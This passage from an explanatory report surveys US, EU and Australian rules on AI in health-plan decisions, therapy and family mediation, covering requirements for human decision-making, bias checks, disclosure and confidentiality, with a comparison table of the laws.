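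A separate California law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must not replace a clinician's decision, and only a licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. The law also forbids discrimination and requires plans to review the tool's accuracy and reliability periodically, without specifying how. Kaiser could argue that a form offering a first appointment does not review medical necessity. The union says patients can't get therapy without the referral, so the form still controls access to care.

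Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, and for some other support if the client consents in writing to its use in recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. It may draft a treatment recommendation only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

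Illinois's ban on using AI to detect emotions in a therapist's practice would apply even to a model that read emotions more accurately and consistently than any therapist. The law is less clear about triage. An intake chatbot that only collected contact details would be administrative, but one that inferred a diagnosis for the clinician's report might count as detecting a mental state.

The Illinois law doesn't require tests of accuracy or bias, because it relies on the professional to catch mistakes. The experiments on biased advice suggest that this protection is weaker than it looks. In 2025, Nevada also passed a law barring companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and Utah passed one requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Disclosure lets people decide whether to trust a chatbot, but it doesn't improve the chatbot's advice.

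A federal rule adopted in 2024 addressed bias more directly. From May 2025, it required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It covered simple scoring systems as well as AI. But "reasonable efforts" could mean anything from conducting a full audit to asking the seller for assurances.

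Two further bills were pending in California in August 2026. Assembly Bill 1979 would forbid clinical decisions based only on an AI system's output. Assembly Bill 2575 would protect health workers from retaliation when they override a system's recommendation, and would make developers and facilities liable for harm to patients. The protection for workers may matter more than it seems, because reviewers who expect retaliation for disagreeing with a system will agree with it more often. The California Hospital Association and Kaiser oppose the second bill. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also criticised it, telling Romeo that medicine needs room for "safe experimentation with oversight".

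| Rule | Consistency | Bias | Human decision | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Consistent accuracy required, no fixed limit | Developers must examine their data | A person must be able to override the system | Required |
| California law on medical necessity | Periodic review of reliability | Discrimination forbidden, no set test | A licensed professional must decide | In the plan's written policies |
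| Illinois therapy law | No requirement | No requirement | A licensed professional must approve recommendations | Written consent for recorded or transcribed sessions |

### Rules for mediators

Mediators' professional rules require impartiality but were mostly written for human mediators. The main American code, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), requires mediators to avoid favouritism, bias and prejudice, withdraw if they can't be impartial, keep what the parties say confidential, and leave the outcome to the parties. The code predates language models and gives no instructions about them, but its principles have some fairly clear consequences for their use. For example, a mediator who pasted a mother's private remarks into a public chatbot would risk breaking confidentiality, however good the reply was.

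The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution and the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution published standards in 2022 that apply more directly. The standards call for online systems to be fair, impartial, transparent, secure and accountable. They are voluntary and don't set a test for impartiality.

The Australian duty to check whether each parent can negotiate freely is more demanding, because it falls on a particular practitioner, who must stop the mediation if either parent cannot. The practitioner could use a model to prepare for that judgement but would still be responsible for it.

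Mediators also find it harder to check their own impartiality when a model does part of the work. They can ask themselves whether they like one parent more, but if a biased model drafts the settlement proposals, they may feel neutral and still put a biased proposal to the parties every time. The swap test described earlier would take a few minutes, but neither the American code nor the 2022 standards specifically require it.
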